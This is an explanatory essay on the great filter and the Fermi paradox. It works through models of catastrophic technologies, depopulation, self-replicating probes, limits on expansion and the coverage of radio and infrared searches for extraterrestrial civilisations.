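If a technology poses a hazard of 1% a year and civilisations take 1,000 years to become safe from it, one in 22,000 survives. If they take about 1,400 years, one in a million survives, and if they take about 5,100 years, one in 10²² does. A fairly modest danger can therefore be a full filter if it lasts long enough and no civilisation becomes safe early.

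Some civilisations probably would become safe early, though. Suppose that safety, like disaster, can arrive at any time, at a constant yearly rate *s*. Each civilisation is then in a race between two random events, and the share that wins is:

*s* / (*s* + *h*)

If civilisations take 1,000 years on average to reach safety, *s* is 0.1% a year. With the same hazard of 1% a year, one civilisation in 11 survives. For only one in a million to survive, the hazard would have to be about a million times *s*, which means disaster would strike, on average, about nine hours after the technology's discovery.

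The truth may lie between these extremes, since becoming safe could take several separate advances. All three cases below have an average wait of 1,000 years and a hazard of 1% a year.

| Route to safety | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 years for everyone | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ten advances in a row, each taking 100 years on average | 1 in 1,024 |
| One advance that could come at any time | 1 in 11 |

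Some civilisations may reach safety by settling other worlds before they discover the deadly technology. The order of inventions differed between the Americas and the Old World, and it could differ far more between planets. If one civilisation in a thousand settles other worlds first, a thousand out of a million escape, however lethal the technology is. For a full filter, the technology must come before settlement almost every time, which is most plausible if a species needs the technology to leave its planet.

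### Sotos's biotechnology model

Biotechnology is the candidate with the most fully worked-out numbers. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculates how long a civilisation lasts when many people are able to end it. *E* is the number of people, groups or states with that ability, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody has done so after *y* years is:

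(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

In Sotos's model, half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(*EP*) years, where *E* is the number of people or groups able to destroy their civilisation and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make it far larger. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million names appeared on scientific papers about genetic techniques, about 180,000 of them on five or more. Sotos also imagines hospitals in which a million people design viruses every working day to treat cancer patients.

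If *E* is one million and *P* is one in a billion, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year. Half of civilisations are gone in about 700 years, and half of the remainder in the next 700. After 80 such periods, or 56,000 years, one in 10²⁴ is left. The visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so Sotos concludes that biotechnology could account for the entire great filter.

But this requires that no civilisation become safe during those 56,000 years. Sotos agrees that one attack wouldn't end a civilisation on several planets, and says that each planet should count separately. He expects biotechnology to come before interstellar settlement because settling other star systems is much harder. But self-sufficient settlements in a species' own planetary system might be enough, since the months of travel between them would act as a long quarantine. By Sotos's numbers, 37% of civilisations would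 survive long enough to build these settlements if it took 1,000 years, and one in 22,000 would if it took 10,000 years.

### Would the danger stay the same?

Sotos keeps *E* and *P* constant, although he doubts that they would be constant in a real civilisation. *Contact Inequality* (2020) compares a constant hazard to the decay of an atomic nucleus, whose chance of decaying does not change with age. A civilisation's hazard could fall with age, because civilisations that last have presumably learned something about surviving, or rise as its technology becomes more powerful.

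Survival depends heavily on whether the hazard rises or falls over time. If the number of people able to cause a catastrophe grew by 2% a year, half of civilisations would be gone in about 135 years instead of 700. But if the hazard started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, 87% of civilisations would never suffer the catastrophe. If it halved every thousand years, 24% would escape. For only one in 10²⁴ to escape, the hazard would have to take about 38,000 years to halve.

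Differences between civilisations matter just as much. Sotos argues that letting *P* vary around its average would shorten lifetimes. This is correct for variation among people within one civilisation, since one person who is certain to attack is enough to end it, but variation between civilisations has the opposite effect. If one civilisation in a thousand has a hazard a thousand times lower than the rest, about 95% of these safer civilisations survive for 56,000 years. Nearly one in a thousand of the original total then remains, instead of one in 10²⁴.

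Models of the whole galaxy often leave out such differences. For simplicity, *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) assigns all intelligent life the same constant chance of destroying itself. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), Balbi and Ćirković warn that drastically different situations can produce the same average lifetime.

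### Defence and recovery

A good defence would lower *E*, because fewer people could then end civilisation. Sotos doubts that any defence would work for long. Influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ from the original in two letters of its genetic code. Few of them would behave differently, but nobody could prepare for every possible virus. A vaccine also has to reach billions of people before the disease does. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, a civilisation could be in danger for a million years.

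These arguments are stronger against vaccines than against defence in general. Air filters, protective suits and sealed shelters can keep out a virus that nobody has identified. They don't have to protect everyone, since a species survives if enough people in a few isolated places do.

Sotos also assumes that no civilisation recovers from its first catastrophe, and he counts a civilisation as dead once it can no longer communicate across space. His model would treat a civilisation that lost this ability for a few centuries as dead, even though it could still spread later.

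An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, shows how much this matters. Cooper imagined ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. They would launch about 1,000 attacks a year at first, and if the first attack were final, civilisation would last about nine hours. Cooper's population instead lasted 8,000 years on average before it fell below 4,000 people, probably because a smaller population contains fewer attackers and so has time to grow back.

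*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years. In the simulation, civilisation collapses if it runs out of resources or suffers a random disaster, and then rebuilds. It is active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future. In one future, the chance of disaster is 0.5% a year, five times as high as in Sotos's example, and rebuilding takes about 50 years. Blanco and colleagues chose such values to fit each future's story, without data on real recoveries, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how likely a civilisation is to recover.

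Recovery alone wouldn't refute Sotos's argument. If nine civilisations in ten recovered from each catastrophe, the 56,000 years would become 560,000, which is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy. But civilisations would have ten times as long to become safe.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Sotos's model needs a technology that lets a few people end civilisation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks whether one exists. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and we have no general way of knowing its colour before we draw it.

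Nick Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, nobody knew that making a bomb would be so hard. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Governments could close every physics department and confiscate glass, but someone would rediscover the method, and some of those who knew it would use it.

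According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

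Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, as in the story about glass and batteries.
- It gives powerful states a reason to use destructive weapons, for instance because whoever strikes first wins.
- It rewards millions of people for doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as a much worse form of global warming would.
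- It carries a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

Even if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the devastation it requires falls well short of a great filter. He counts as devastation either the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade. A civilisation could suffer either and still reach other stars. He mentions a stronger version that involves existential catastrophe, but the paper is mostly about the weaker one.

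The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the technologies humans could discover, and those available to other civilisations may differ. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. The same experiment is harmless on Earth. Nielsen concludes that such "recipes for ruin" depend on accidents of a planet's history as well as on the laws of physics.

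The range of motives could also differ between species. A species whose members were much more alike, or much easier to govern, might never live in Bostrom's default condition. For black balls to act as a great filter, nearly every civilisation must draw one while in that condition and stay in it until disaster strikes.

### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Nuclear war is the most familiar candidate. Its universality is uncertain, because fissile uranium becomes scarcer as a planet ages. It easily meets the invisibility condition, since a war on one planet would leave little that we could see from another star. The main difficulty is lethality. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though other scholars think the risk was always very low. Even if war were certain, it would have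 to kill everyone, or end technology permanently, on almost every planet where it happened. Alexander considers nuclear war an unlikely filter for this reason in *Don't fear the Filter* (2014).

Engineered pandemics are a more universal risk, because almost any species would want to cure its diseases. They could also be easier to start than a nuclear war. Bostrom imagines a disease that five semi-skilled people could create in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. If this were possible, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, given that groups such as al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have already sought biological weapons. But such a disease might not kill everyone, because it would spread less easily as fewer people remained to infect, and people on remote islands or in submarines might never be exposed to it. To cause extinction,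 attackers might have to release several diseases or hunt down the survivors.

Both candidates would also leave other species alive. Hanson argues in *Two Types of Future Filters* that even a disaster that killed most animals and plants would probably only delay the rise of a visible civilisation, because something like us could evolve again. Earth may stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years, and he doubts that evolution has had to pass any hard step in the last half billion years.

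That argument depends on intelligence being easy to evolve. If language or technology was a hard step, as Prokopenko and colleagues suspect of language, Earth might never produce another civilisation. And if another intelligent species did evolve, it would probably encounter the same deadly technology. A hundred attempts on every planet would mean a hundred times as many civilisations for the filter to stop. A weak filter couldn't stop that many, though a nearly perfect one might.

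*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) sets its extinction probabilities at 10% because life on Earth has survived every global catastrophe since the Cambrian period began about 540 million years ago. That record is weak evidence about technology, because none of those catastrophes involved weapons. It is also subject to an observer selection effect, since nobody would be here to study the record if all life on Earth had died.

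### Physics experiments and too much control

A disastrous physics experiment comes closest to the lethality a filter needs. It could destroy the planet, leaving no survivors and no chance for another species to evolve. It could happen by accident, so a peaceful civilisation would be as vulnerable as a warlike one. Physicists have considered whether a particle collider might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Some have also considered whether a collider might destabilise empty space, but if another civilisation had caused that disaster, it would probably have reached us already, because it would spread at nearly the speed of light.

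There is no good evidence that any such experiment exists. Cosmic rays with more energy than any collider has reached have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them. This suggests that high-energy collisions are safe, but it is weaker evidence about other laboratory experiments. Nielsen points out that natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, while a scientist can look for a particular one.

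Calculations can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The bomb released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the yield. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than an earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

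To act as a great filter, a dangerous experiment would also have to be one that almost every species performs before it reaches other planets. It is doubtful that collider experiments meet this condition, since a species can get there without building a large collider.

Bostrom suggests that surveillance and stronger global government could protect a vulnerable world, though he warns that they might lead to totalitarian rule. Hanson describes wars and most other disasters as failures of "too little coordination", which a world government might prevent. But he points out that a government strong enough to do that could also forbid anyone to settle other stars, perhaps for fear that the colonists would one day become more powerful than their home. A ban that lasted as long as life did would be a filter caused by too much coordination. Hanson thinks both kinds of filter are unlikely and is about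 equally worried by them. To act as a great filter, a permanent ban would need almost no exceptions, as would a deadly weapon.

### A filter without a weapon

Nobody would have to attack anyone, or make a mistake in the laboratory, if civilisations simply stopped having enough children. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes this as a new great filter. He expects four things to reduce births in any intelligent species:

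1. It reaches the top of its food chain, so it no longer needs many offspring to make up for those that predators eat.
2. Its medicine keeps more of its young alive.
3. It invents contraception.
4. It becomes comfortable enough that having children competes with other ways of spending a life.

On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. Dougan expects it to settle at about 1.35. In his forecast, the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 10 million by about 2550 and reaches 10,000 soon after the year 3000. If births fell to 0.6 per woman, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

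Depopulation largely meets two of the three conditions. Medicine and contraception are useful to almost any species that cares for its young, and empty cities would be invisible from another star. Dougan expects machines to stop once nobody needs them, so they would not spread in their makers' place. Depopulation also resembles Bostrom's disaster of many small actions, because a species can die out even when each couple makes a reasonable choice.

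Lethality is again the weak point. Evolution can explain why lions have fewer young than mice, but lions still have enough to replace themselves. Extinction therefore depends on the fourth factor, which Dougan calls the most controversial. He argues that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate, but births per woman in the United States rose from about 2.2 in the 1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s, during the baby boom.

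The forecast also treats humanity as one population with one birth rate. If a million people kept having large families and grew by 1% a year, they would number ten billion in about 920 years, roughly the time Dougan's population takes to fall from its peak to 10,000. The Amish of North America have grown much faster, doubling about every 20 years. Their descendants might eventually choose smaller families too, but for humanity to die out, every such group would have to do so and never change back. Hanson similarly expected that if an event removed the desire to settle space from most of a population, selection would bring it back wherever variation remained.

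A shrinking population might also lose the conditions that made it shrink. In Henrich's model, small groups struggle to keep difficult skills. Making modern contraceptives is one such skill, and if it were lost, numbers could rise again. Dougan considers such cycles of decline and recovery possible but sees no evidence for them. If they occurred, they could still keep a species from reaching other stars, as long as each decline came before it had spread.

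### Remedies converge too

If civilisations tend to discover the same dangers, they probably think of many of the same precautions. Carl Shulman concludes from this in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) that if almost every civilisation at our stage fails, then almost none adopts a plan that works, so our adopting a particular plan is strong evidence that it will fail. He compares us to a man in an old story who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him.

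Suppose one civilisation in a million survives and one in ten adopts a certain precaution, such as a treaty against biological weapons. Even if every survivor adopts it, only one in 100,000 adopters survives. But a precaution that only one civilisation in a million adopts could work every time. Shulman therefore thinks we could trust a plan only if we were very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it, perhaps because of some bizarre fluke. Knowing about the great filter doesn't make us unusual, since other civilisations could also have noticed an empty sky.

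The inference is much weaker for a partial filter. If one civilisation in a hundred survives and one in ten takes the precaution, up to 10% of those that take it could survive. The inference also assumes that others took the precaution as early and carried it out as well as we would. If they signed a treaty only after the first attack, for example, its failure would be little evidence against signing one earlier.

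A precaution can be worth taking even if the filter is nearly perfect. Shulman notes that it might, for example, raise our chances of passing the filter from one in ten million to one in a million, which would still leave us almost certain to fail. If the filter is behind us, few or no other civilisations have tried our precautions, so the silence is not evidence that the precautions don't work.

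## Would civilisations that survive spread through space?

A lethal technology can explain the Great Silence only if civilisations would otherwise have spread, and in ways that we would notice.

### Why those that spread would dominate

Hanson argues that selection favours variants that spread, whether or not most intelligent beings want to travel. Such variants leave more descendants, which tend to resemble them, so spreaders eventually make up most of the population. Crabgrass spreads this way without having any purpose, and Hanson expects the same pattern in cultures and organisations. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, European states that were competing with one another filled the gap.

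Suppose that 99.9% of a species stays on its home planet and keeps its numbers constant, while the other 0.1% leaves and doubles in number every 10,000 years. The travellers match the others in number after about 100,000 years and outnumber them by about a thousand to one after 200,000 years, even if nobody else leaves the planet.

Competition among settlers would favour speed, since those who travelled slowly or lingered would find the best sites already occupied. Hanson adds that even people who spent their lives in virtual reality would want more matter and energy to run better computers.

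Bostrom makes a similar argument about whole civilisations. A civilisation that prefers to stay at home might change its mind after a hundred years or fifty thousand, and either delay is too short to matter. If it never does, some other civilisation may expand instead, and only one needs to do so for life to spread through space.

Hart had made this argument in 1975, using the example of an imaginary planet, Vega III. A lack of interest in space might explain why its inhabitants didn't visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but not why they also stayed away in 599,000 BC and ever after, or why everyone on other planets did the same. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that might suit one culture and applying it to every culture of every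 species, for all time.

### Probes that copy themselves

Bostrom thinks a civilisation would be much more likely to send self-replicating probes than settlers. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years to cross it. Allowing time to build copies along the way, he estimates that probes could reach every planet in a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might take 20 million years.

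Even very slow ships would be fast enough to settle the galaxy. Wright and colleagues imagine ships travelling at one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as today's interplanetary probes. Each settled system launches one every 10,000 years, and the technology never improves. A trip to a nearby star takes roughly 100,000 years. But the stars move relative to one another at about the same speed as the ships, so new ones keep drifting into range while settled ones carry their inhabitants around the galaxy. Wright and colleagues compare this to the mixing of a gas, and conclude that the civilisation would fill the galaxy within 100 million to a billion years. William Newman and Carl Sagan had estimated in 1981 that a civilisation with no population growth might take 10 billion years, but their model treated the stars as fixed.

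Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes how Tipler strengthened Hart's argument with the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. Tipler assumed rockets no better than those of 1980 and a machine about as intelligent as a human that could build anything, including itself. According to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, he calculated that a civilisation with this technology would explore the galaxy within about 300 million years.

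Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build such a machine. They calculated that uncontrolled probes could multiply to about 10⁴⁷ within 150 generations, consuming the galaxy and then one another. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that Sagan and Newman also suggested some civilisations might build machines to prey on the probes.

Neither suggestion easily explains an empty galaxy, because every civilisation would have to be cautious, or hunters would have to spread wherever probes might go. Hanson asks why hunters would not also settle the systems they visited, since this would give them more hunters and deny resources to their rivals. Wright and colleagues add that hunters able to adapt and succeed everywhere would amount to a galaxy-spanning civilisation. We might still fail to notice them if they were small and built little besides copies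 of themselves.

Sagan and Newman also expected civilisations to survive only if they lost their aggression and territoriality, which would make them unlikely to expand. Hanson answers that the urge to settle new places has no known connection to the urge to fight, except that powerful groups tend to do more of both.

### How feasible are the probes?

In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) argues that engineers could prevent runaway copying. Error-correcting codes would stop the design from changing, and a counter would stop each line of probes after a set number of generations, much as most human cells can divide only a limited number of times. If some probes evolved into predators anyway, then under standard models the numbers of predators and prey would rise and fall without either dying out.

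The probes would also take few resources to send, because the sender would build only the first one or two. *The Prospect of Von Neumann Probes* (2022), a journal editorial, reports Ellery's estimate that the probes could colonise the galaxy in 24 generations, or about a million years, with each building at most 48 copies. These figures are consistent with every probe building two copies per generation and continuing to work, so that the number of probes triples each time. After 24 generations there would be 3²⁴, or about 280 billion, probes, which is more than the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars.

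Nobody has built a machine that can mine rock, refine it and turn it into a complete copy of itself. *Self-Replicating Probes Are Imminent*, an earlier paper by Ellery, describes a useful step towards one, 3D-printed electric motors whose materials should be available in every star system. Ellery also argues that because humans are developing this technology, any other civilisation must have developed it already. This infers convergence from a single civilisation that has not yet built a self-replicating probe.

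If Ellery's safeguards work, they also weaken Hanson's argument. Selection can't act on perfect copies, so the probes would go only as far as their designers chose. With a limit of ten generations, one probe would become at most about 59,000. If the safeguards failed, probes that ignored the limit would soon outnumber the rest, which is what Sagan and Newman feared. Any civilisation cautious enough to build safe probes might therefore also keep their number small.

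### When selection might fail

Selection needs variation, inheritance and competition, and a unified world government could suppress all three. Hanson accepts this, and expects expansion only while a society lets many of its members hold different views and act on them. He thinks a government would have to control childbearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas to escape selection. It also couldn't be very democratic, or selection would work through politics instead.

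A government that only wanted to prevent settlement might not need so much power. It could leave families and ideas alone and watch the launch sites, since a starship would be hard to build in secret. A small self-replicating probe would be harder to police, because a single launch might be enough. A ban would have to begin before anyone left, because control would be nearly impossible once settlers had reached other stars. Wright and colleagues point out that even radio messages would take years or centuries to pass between settlements, so each would develop its own culture.

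Even without any government, colonists' descendants might also fail to inherit the urge to expand. In the physicist Geoffrey Landis's 1998 model, some colonies, chosen at random, found new ones and others don't. If too few do, expansion stalls and leaves large regions empty. Hanson would expect the descendants to share their ancestors' urge to move, but nobody knows whether it would survive thousands of years of settled life. Wright and colleagues object that models like Landis's treat the stars as fixed, when their motion would keep bringing new ones within reach.

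Life on Earth is also an imperfect guide to whether civilisations would spread through space. Hanson and Bostrom both stress that life here has spread almost everywhere it could, but past selection mostly favoured moving into habitats similar to the old ones. A seed that drifts to an island still finds air, water and soil, and the first people in the Americas could hunt and gather wherever they stopped. Travellers between stars would find nothing to live on along the way. Even Antarctica, which has breathable air and plenty of frozen water, has no self-supporting town, though thousands of people work there each summer. Life did move from the sea to the land, a very different habitat, but it could do so gradually, by way of shores and mudflats.

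A species might make the same kind of gradual move by first learning to live off the asteroids around its own star. Other planetary systems would then be familiar habitats. Ellery notes that rocky debris falling onto white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, has much the same main ingredients as our own asteroids. The crossing between stars would still be new, and selection could favour people who make such crossings only after somebody had survived one, so selection can't explain the first crossing.

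### Staying at home has to last

A lethal technology and a preference for staying at home would each have to affect nearly every civilisation. But a lethal technology has to work only once, while the preference has to last as long as the civilisation does. Suppose a peaceful, stay-at-home civilisation has a one in a million chance each century of starting to expand. Over 500 million years, more than 99% of such civilisations would do so. Many could have had that long, since the average Earth-like planet is more than a billion years older than ours.

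This calculation assumes that the chance never falls. A civilisation that had made its institutions almost unchangeable might bring that chance close to zero. Otherwise, a preference against expanding is a much weaker filter than extinction.

Different civilisations could stay at home for different reasons. *The Prospect of Von Neumann Probes* describes Döbler's proposal that a set of explanations, each suited to a different kind of civilisation, might together account for the lack of any sign of them. But the set would have to cover every civilisation, even as civilisations changed. The editorial concludes that only a stable explanation, such as interstellar travel being impractical, is universal enough.

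### Technology as a passing phase

The science fiction writer Karl Schroeder imagined a less deliberate end to expansion in his novel *Permanence* (2002). Ćirković's essay of the same name treats the idea as a serious hypothesis. Intelligence is an adaptation like any other, so a species keeps it only while it helps. Cave fish lose their eyes in the dark, and birds on islands without predators often lose the ability to fly.

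In Schroeder's story, conscious thought evolves to deal with unforeseen situations, and whatever a species has mastered becomes instinct. We throw stones without calculating their paths, and a very old species might maintain its machines without thinking. Its descendants would then adapt their bodies to each world they lived on and stop needing machines. One character compares humans with crocodiles. People could move into a swamp and keep it drained, but over thousands or millions of years something would go wrong, and the crocodiles would return because they only have to swim and eat.

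Technology would therefore be a temporary phase between two much longer periods of direct biological adaptation, and its short duration would account for most of the great filter. Faster progress wouldn't help, because it would only end this phase sooner.

Ćirković thinks the proposal deserves attention but sees clear flaws in it. A civilisation that knew of the danger could build layers of safeguards, each ready to take over when the previous one failed. Each layer might eventually fail, but he sees no reason why a large system would have to fail if the civilisation kept extending it. The proposal also assumes that species become steadily better adapted, but mass extinctions on Earth have often killed well-adapted species through bad luck. He suspects the solution to the Fermi paradox will combine gradual change with catastrophes.

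Timing is another difficulty. Schroeder's species can travel between stars for millions of years before they lose the ability, which is long enough to cross the galaxy at the speeds Bostrom considers. They would also leave ruins, like those his characters spend much of the novel studying. The proposal can explain why nobody is here now, but has more trouble explaining why nobody ever rebuilt the solar system.

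Schroeder and Hanson both rely on natural selection, but they apply it to different places. On a comfortable, settled world, selection might well favour people who don't waste effort on machines, but at the edge of the settled region, nobody can reach another star without them. If each settlement founds more than one lasting successor, on average, before it loses its technology, the number of technological settlements keeps growing. A lethal technology can end a civilisation while it still lives on one planet, whereas this gradual loss of technology would have to overtake nearly all of its settlements, one after another.

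### A ceiling on technology

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astronomer Robin Corbet suggests that civilisations converge on a level of technology not far above ours and then stop advancing. As evidence of a slowdown, he cites a study that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive, and notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. A few slow decades are weak evidence for a permanent limit or for what will happen over the next million years. Humanity's total energy supply had also doubled in 30 years, as Wright and colleagues noted in 2014.

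If there is a ceiling, though, it would be more universal than any lethal technology. Corbet argues that it would follow from the laws of physics and so would apply to all civilisations, whatever their biology or politics, without requiring them all to make the same choice or mistake.

The technological ceiling he describes is too high to prevent expansion by itself. He accepts that existing or near-future technology might reach the nearest stars, and mentions designs for probes that would travel at 12% and 20% of the speed of light. In his account, civilisations decide that expansion isn't worthwhile because they fear that self-replicating probes might become dangerous, and they lose interest because everyone they meet has much the same technology.

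Corbet illustrates this with an example of 100,000 civilisations scattered evenly through the galaxy. One of them sends out probes that advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, and stops exploring after it has met 100 others. This takes about 1.9 million years. By then the probes have travelled about 1,800 light years and explored 0.1% of the galaxy.

But if all 100,000 civilisations did this, an average star would receive probes from 100 of them. Even if only the first civilisation in each region sent probes, most stars would be visited. Boredom limits how far each civilisation explores, but it doesn't keep probes away from us. Corbet suggests that many civilisations might detect their neighbours by radio first and so never send probes, and that Earth would not interest the others much. His solution still depends on a universal preference, because it needs either enough civilisations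 to stop exploring or all of them to decide against self-replicating probes. He says this requirement may be the weakest link in his argument.

### Living within limits

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) question the assumption that civilisations grow exponentially. Such growth can't continue forever on a finite planet, so it must end in either collapse or slower growth. Some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, never expanded exponentially. Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that the lack of evidence for extraterrestrial civilisations rules out only those that keep growing fast. Slower-growing ones could exist, and could even travel in space, without having filled the galaxy.

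Every species on a planet has some reason to limit the growth of its energy use, because all the energy it uses eventually becomes heat. Wright and colleagues calculate that if humanity's energy supply kept doubling every 30 years, it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 400 years. If none of that energy came from the Sun, it would warm the planet by about 50°C.

Moving into space would only postpone the problem. In 2002 the engineer Colin McInnes described a "light cage", in which the speed of light limits a civilisation's growth. Suppose a civilisation grows by 1% a year and needs a volume of space in proportion to its size. The radius of that volume must then grow by about a third of a percent a year. At a radius of 300 light years, the edge would have to advance at the speed of light. After that, growth has to slow. But a sphere of that size contains hundreds of thousands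 of stars, far too many for a disaster on a single planet to matter.

In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) expects lasting civilisations to keep their economies steady or even shrink them. He also describes a proposal by Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett that civilisations that keep accelerating eventually suffer an "asymptotic burnout", because their demand for energy heads towards infinity in a finite time. Repeated crises would make collapse more likely. If the collapse were permanent and came before a civilisation settled space, growth itself could act as the great filter, but like a deadly virus, it would have to destroy nearly every civilisation to do so.

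The gentler version, in which civilisations learn to live within their limits, doesn't imply that they stay at home. Wright and colleagues argue that it rests on confusing the growth of one civilisation with the spread of many settlements. In their slow-ship model, each settlement could keep its population and energy use constant forever, and the spread would continue as long as each launched a ship every 10,000 years for any reason. Sustainable settlements would spread more reliably because they would last longer. People also wouldn't need overcrowding as a reason to leave. A starship could never carry enough passengers to relieve it, and the Europeans who first settled the Americas left in small groups for various social and political reasons.

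Low energy use is a better explanation for why we might not see such settlements. A civilisation that took only a little of each star's light would give off little waste heat, much like the quiet expanders in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. But settlements too far apart to govern one another would all have to keep their energy use low for millions or billions of years. Any that used more energy could support more people and launch more ships, so selection would favour the settlements that were easiest to see.

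## What does a silent sky tell us about our own prospects?

Every argument for a late filter starts from the absence of visible civilisations, so it depends on how hard astronomers have looked and what they would have noticed. They have mostly searched for radio signals and the waste heat of huge structures. Hardly anyone has searched for objects left in our solar system.

### Radio signals

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which are confined to a tiny range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a search of more than 70,000 stars with the Green Bank Telescope. The search picked up about 100 million candidate signals, all of which came from human technology. Margot concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years host a transmitter that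 the search could have detected.

The limit covers only very powerful transmitters, though. The strongest one on Earth was the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, and Margot's search could detect a copy of it only within 415 light years. To be detected at 20,000 light years, a transmitter would have to be about 2,300 times as powerful and point at us all the time.

Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over many frequencies, and other civilisations may also have moved on from narrowband signals. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for this kind of emission within about 330 light years and found 51 radio sources almost exactly where a star was. Fifty of these stars belong to types that emit radio waves naturally, and the last source turned out not to be at the star. But for a typical star in the sample, Croft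 could have detected a steady signal only if it was at least about a million times as strong as Earth's total radio leakage. The search would have missed a twin of Earth around nearly any of these stars, unless its inhabitants happened to aim a powerful radar at us during an observation.

Radio astronomers use the term "cosmic haystack" for all the directions, distances, frequencies and kinds of signal they could search. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) compares the share that large radio searches had covered to a large hot tub or small swimming pool of water out of all Earth's oceans. The astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues had earlier estimated the share at between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres of ocean. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), the range reflects whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion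 years.

New searches add little to the total. The Allen Telescope Array in California is starting a survey of the part of the sky opposite the Sun. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) estimates that the planned survey will cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, equivalent to 7 to 41 litres of Earth's oceans. The SETI@home project, which analysed radio data on volunteers' home computers, reached its best sensitivity over only about 2% of the sky, according to *SETI@home* (2025).

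*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that these fractions are hard to interpret, partly because they give so much weight to high frequencies. They also depend on how astronomers define the haystack. Doubling its frequency range would halve the fraction searched, even though astronomers would know just as much about the sky as before.

The small fraction searched so far matters a great deal for quiet civilisations, but much less for Hanson's argument, which is about a galaxy packed with settlers. A glass of seawater with no fish in it can't rule out fish in the ocean, but it does rule out an ocean packed solid with them.

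### Waste heat

Settlers who used much of a galaxy's starlight would be easier to detect. A Dyson sphere is a set of collectors around a star, usually imagined as a loose swarm. Telescopes can detect its waste heat as infrared radiation.

In an August 2026 paper led by Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues modelled the stars, gas, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found that adding Dyson spheres didn't better explain the light from any of them. In trials with artificial signals, the method could detect swarms that absorbed as little as 4 to 5% of the starlight, at least in galaxies that had stopped forming stars. The team concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that absorb a quarter of the starlight.

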